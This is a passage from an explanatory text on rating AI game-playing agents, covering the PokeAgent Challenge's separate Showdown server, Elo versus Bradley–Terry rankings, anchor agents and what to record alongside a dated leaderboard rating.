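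Testing on a human ladder can also change the meta-game that researchers want to measure. In a policy review that began in December 2025, Showdown raised the concern that bots distort the usage statistics that determine its tiers. A bot that plays thousands of games with one team makes that team look popular, which might lead the community to change the rules. The review ended in April 2026 with technical limits on bots instead of a ban. The problem is smaller in VGC because the game's publisher sets its rules without using Showdown's statistics.

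### A separate server for agents

For *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) ran a separate Showdown server for AI agents to avoid interfering with human players. Over 100 teams took part in the wider competition, which was linked to the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The competition covered two formats, one from the first generation of the game and one from the ninth.

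From July to October, teams could practise under any number of usernames and restart with a new rating at any time. This is convenient for development, but it makes measurement worse because one team can fill the pool with near-copies of its agent. For the two-week qualifying stage, the organisers reset the leaderboard and allowed one username per team.

The organisers ranked agents mainly by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to their full history of battles, with at least 250 battles each, because Showdown's own Elo rating was too noisy for this. They still used Elo to fill two of the eight places in each final. A team can raise its Elo late on regardless of earlier results, and the organisers wanted to encourage teams to keep playing. In a comparison across more than 1.6 million matches, all the rating methods they tried produced the same top three agents, but the Elo and Bradley–Terry rankings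 often differed from fourth place down, sometimes by more than their error bars.

The organisers also entered their own agents. They published some at the start but kept several of the strongest private, so participants could test against those only by playing on the leaderboard. Many participants finished slightly above the best public agent, and a smaller group was competitive with the private ones. Many entries probably started at about the level of the best public agent and improved a little, since 13 of the 16 places in the finals went to teams that had built on the organisers' public agents. Over-fitting to the public agents could also explain the results, but it is a less simple explanation.

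The rules made a large difference. FoulPlay came first among the participants in the newer format and eighth in the older one. The time limits hurt language-model agents, which often ran out of time or switched to a simpler method to avoid doing so. Karten and colleagues have since added a leaderboard with a much longer timer. The two leaderboards measure different things, even for the same model on the same server.

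An AI-only pool may still predict results against people. In the newer format, FoulPlay finished ahead of the best private agent, Kadabra3, followed by the best public one, Abra. They ranked in the same order against people, with GXE figures of over 80%, 64% and 50%. This is encouraging, but three agents are too few to rely on, and the human results come from different times.

GXE scores don't transfer easily between ladders. PA-Agent, the winner in the older format, had a GXE of 80% on the AI server, meaning an 80% chance of beating a random AI agent. Kadabra3 also had 80%, but on the human ladder, where GXE is the chance of beating a random person. On the AI server, where both agents played, Kadabra3 finished ahead.

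The server has continued as a permanent leaderboard. The organisers keep all their own agents active on it, and these agents can serve as anchors for as long as the server runs. They are more varied than a single engine with adjustable strength, but many come from the same family and probably share weaknesses.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe MindGames, another competition at NeurIPS 2025, as a live arena with four card-style games that test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other players know and want. In any open arena, the mix of opponents depends on who enters and how often they play, so an agent that enters in the last week may face a very different field from one that entered in the first, even if the organisers change nothing. Keeping a few fixed agents active throughout, as the Pokémon organisers did, would make early and late results easier to compare.

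### What to record with a dated rating

A rating needs enough information with it for readers to understand it after the leaderboard changes. The table uses GPT-5.5's November rating of 283.6 as an example.

| Part of the record | What it should include | GPT-5.5 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Exact versions of all opponents and the results against each | 38 other models, 16 of which joined after the first release |
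| Harness | Prompts, software version and reasoning settings, for the opponents too | Its own harness unchanged, eight opponents' harnesses updated |
| Rules | Games, formats, time limits and how much each game counts | Ten games with equal weight |
| Allocation | Number of matches against each opponent in each game, with dates | 7,410 matches, with poker ending on 8 October and the other games on 11 November |
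| Anchor | The fixed point of the scale and which anchors can still play | Average of 15 unchanged entries set to 165.5, three of them retired |

On a human ladder, the opponent pool is harder to describe because nobody can list the opponents' strategies. The opponents' average rating, the date and that month's usage statistics are a reasonable substitute for such a list. *PokaiTrainer* names its VGC rule set, Regulation M-B, so a later researcher can at least tell which Pokémon and mechanics were allowed.

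Individual match results are more useful than any summary because researchers can use them years later to drop newly added models, weight the games differently or try another rating method. Plomecka and colleagues could identify the cause of the allocation effect because they still had the separate results for each game. But saved results can't replace matches that were never played, so evaluators have to arrange the matches that connect old and new models before the old ones become unavailable.
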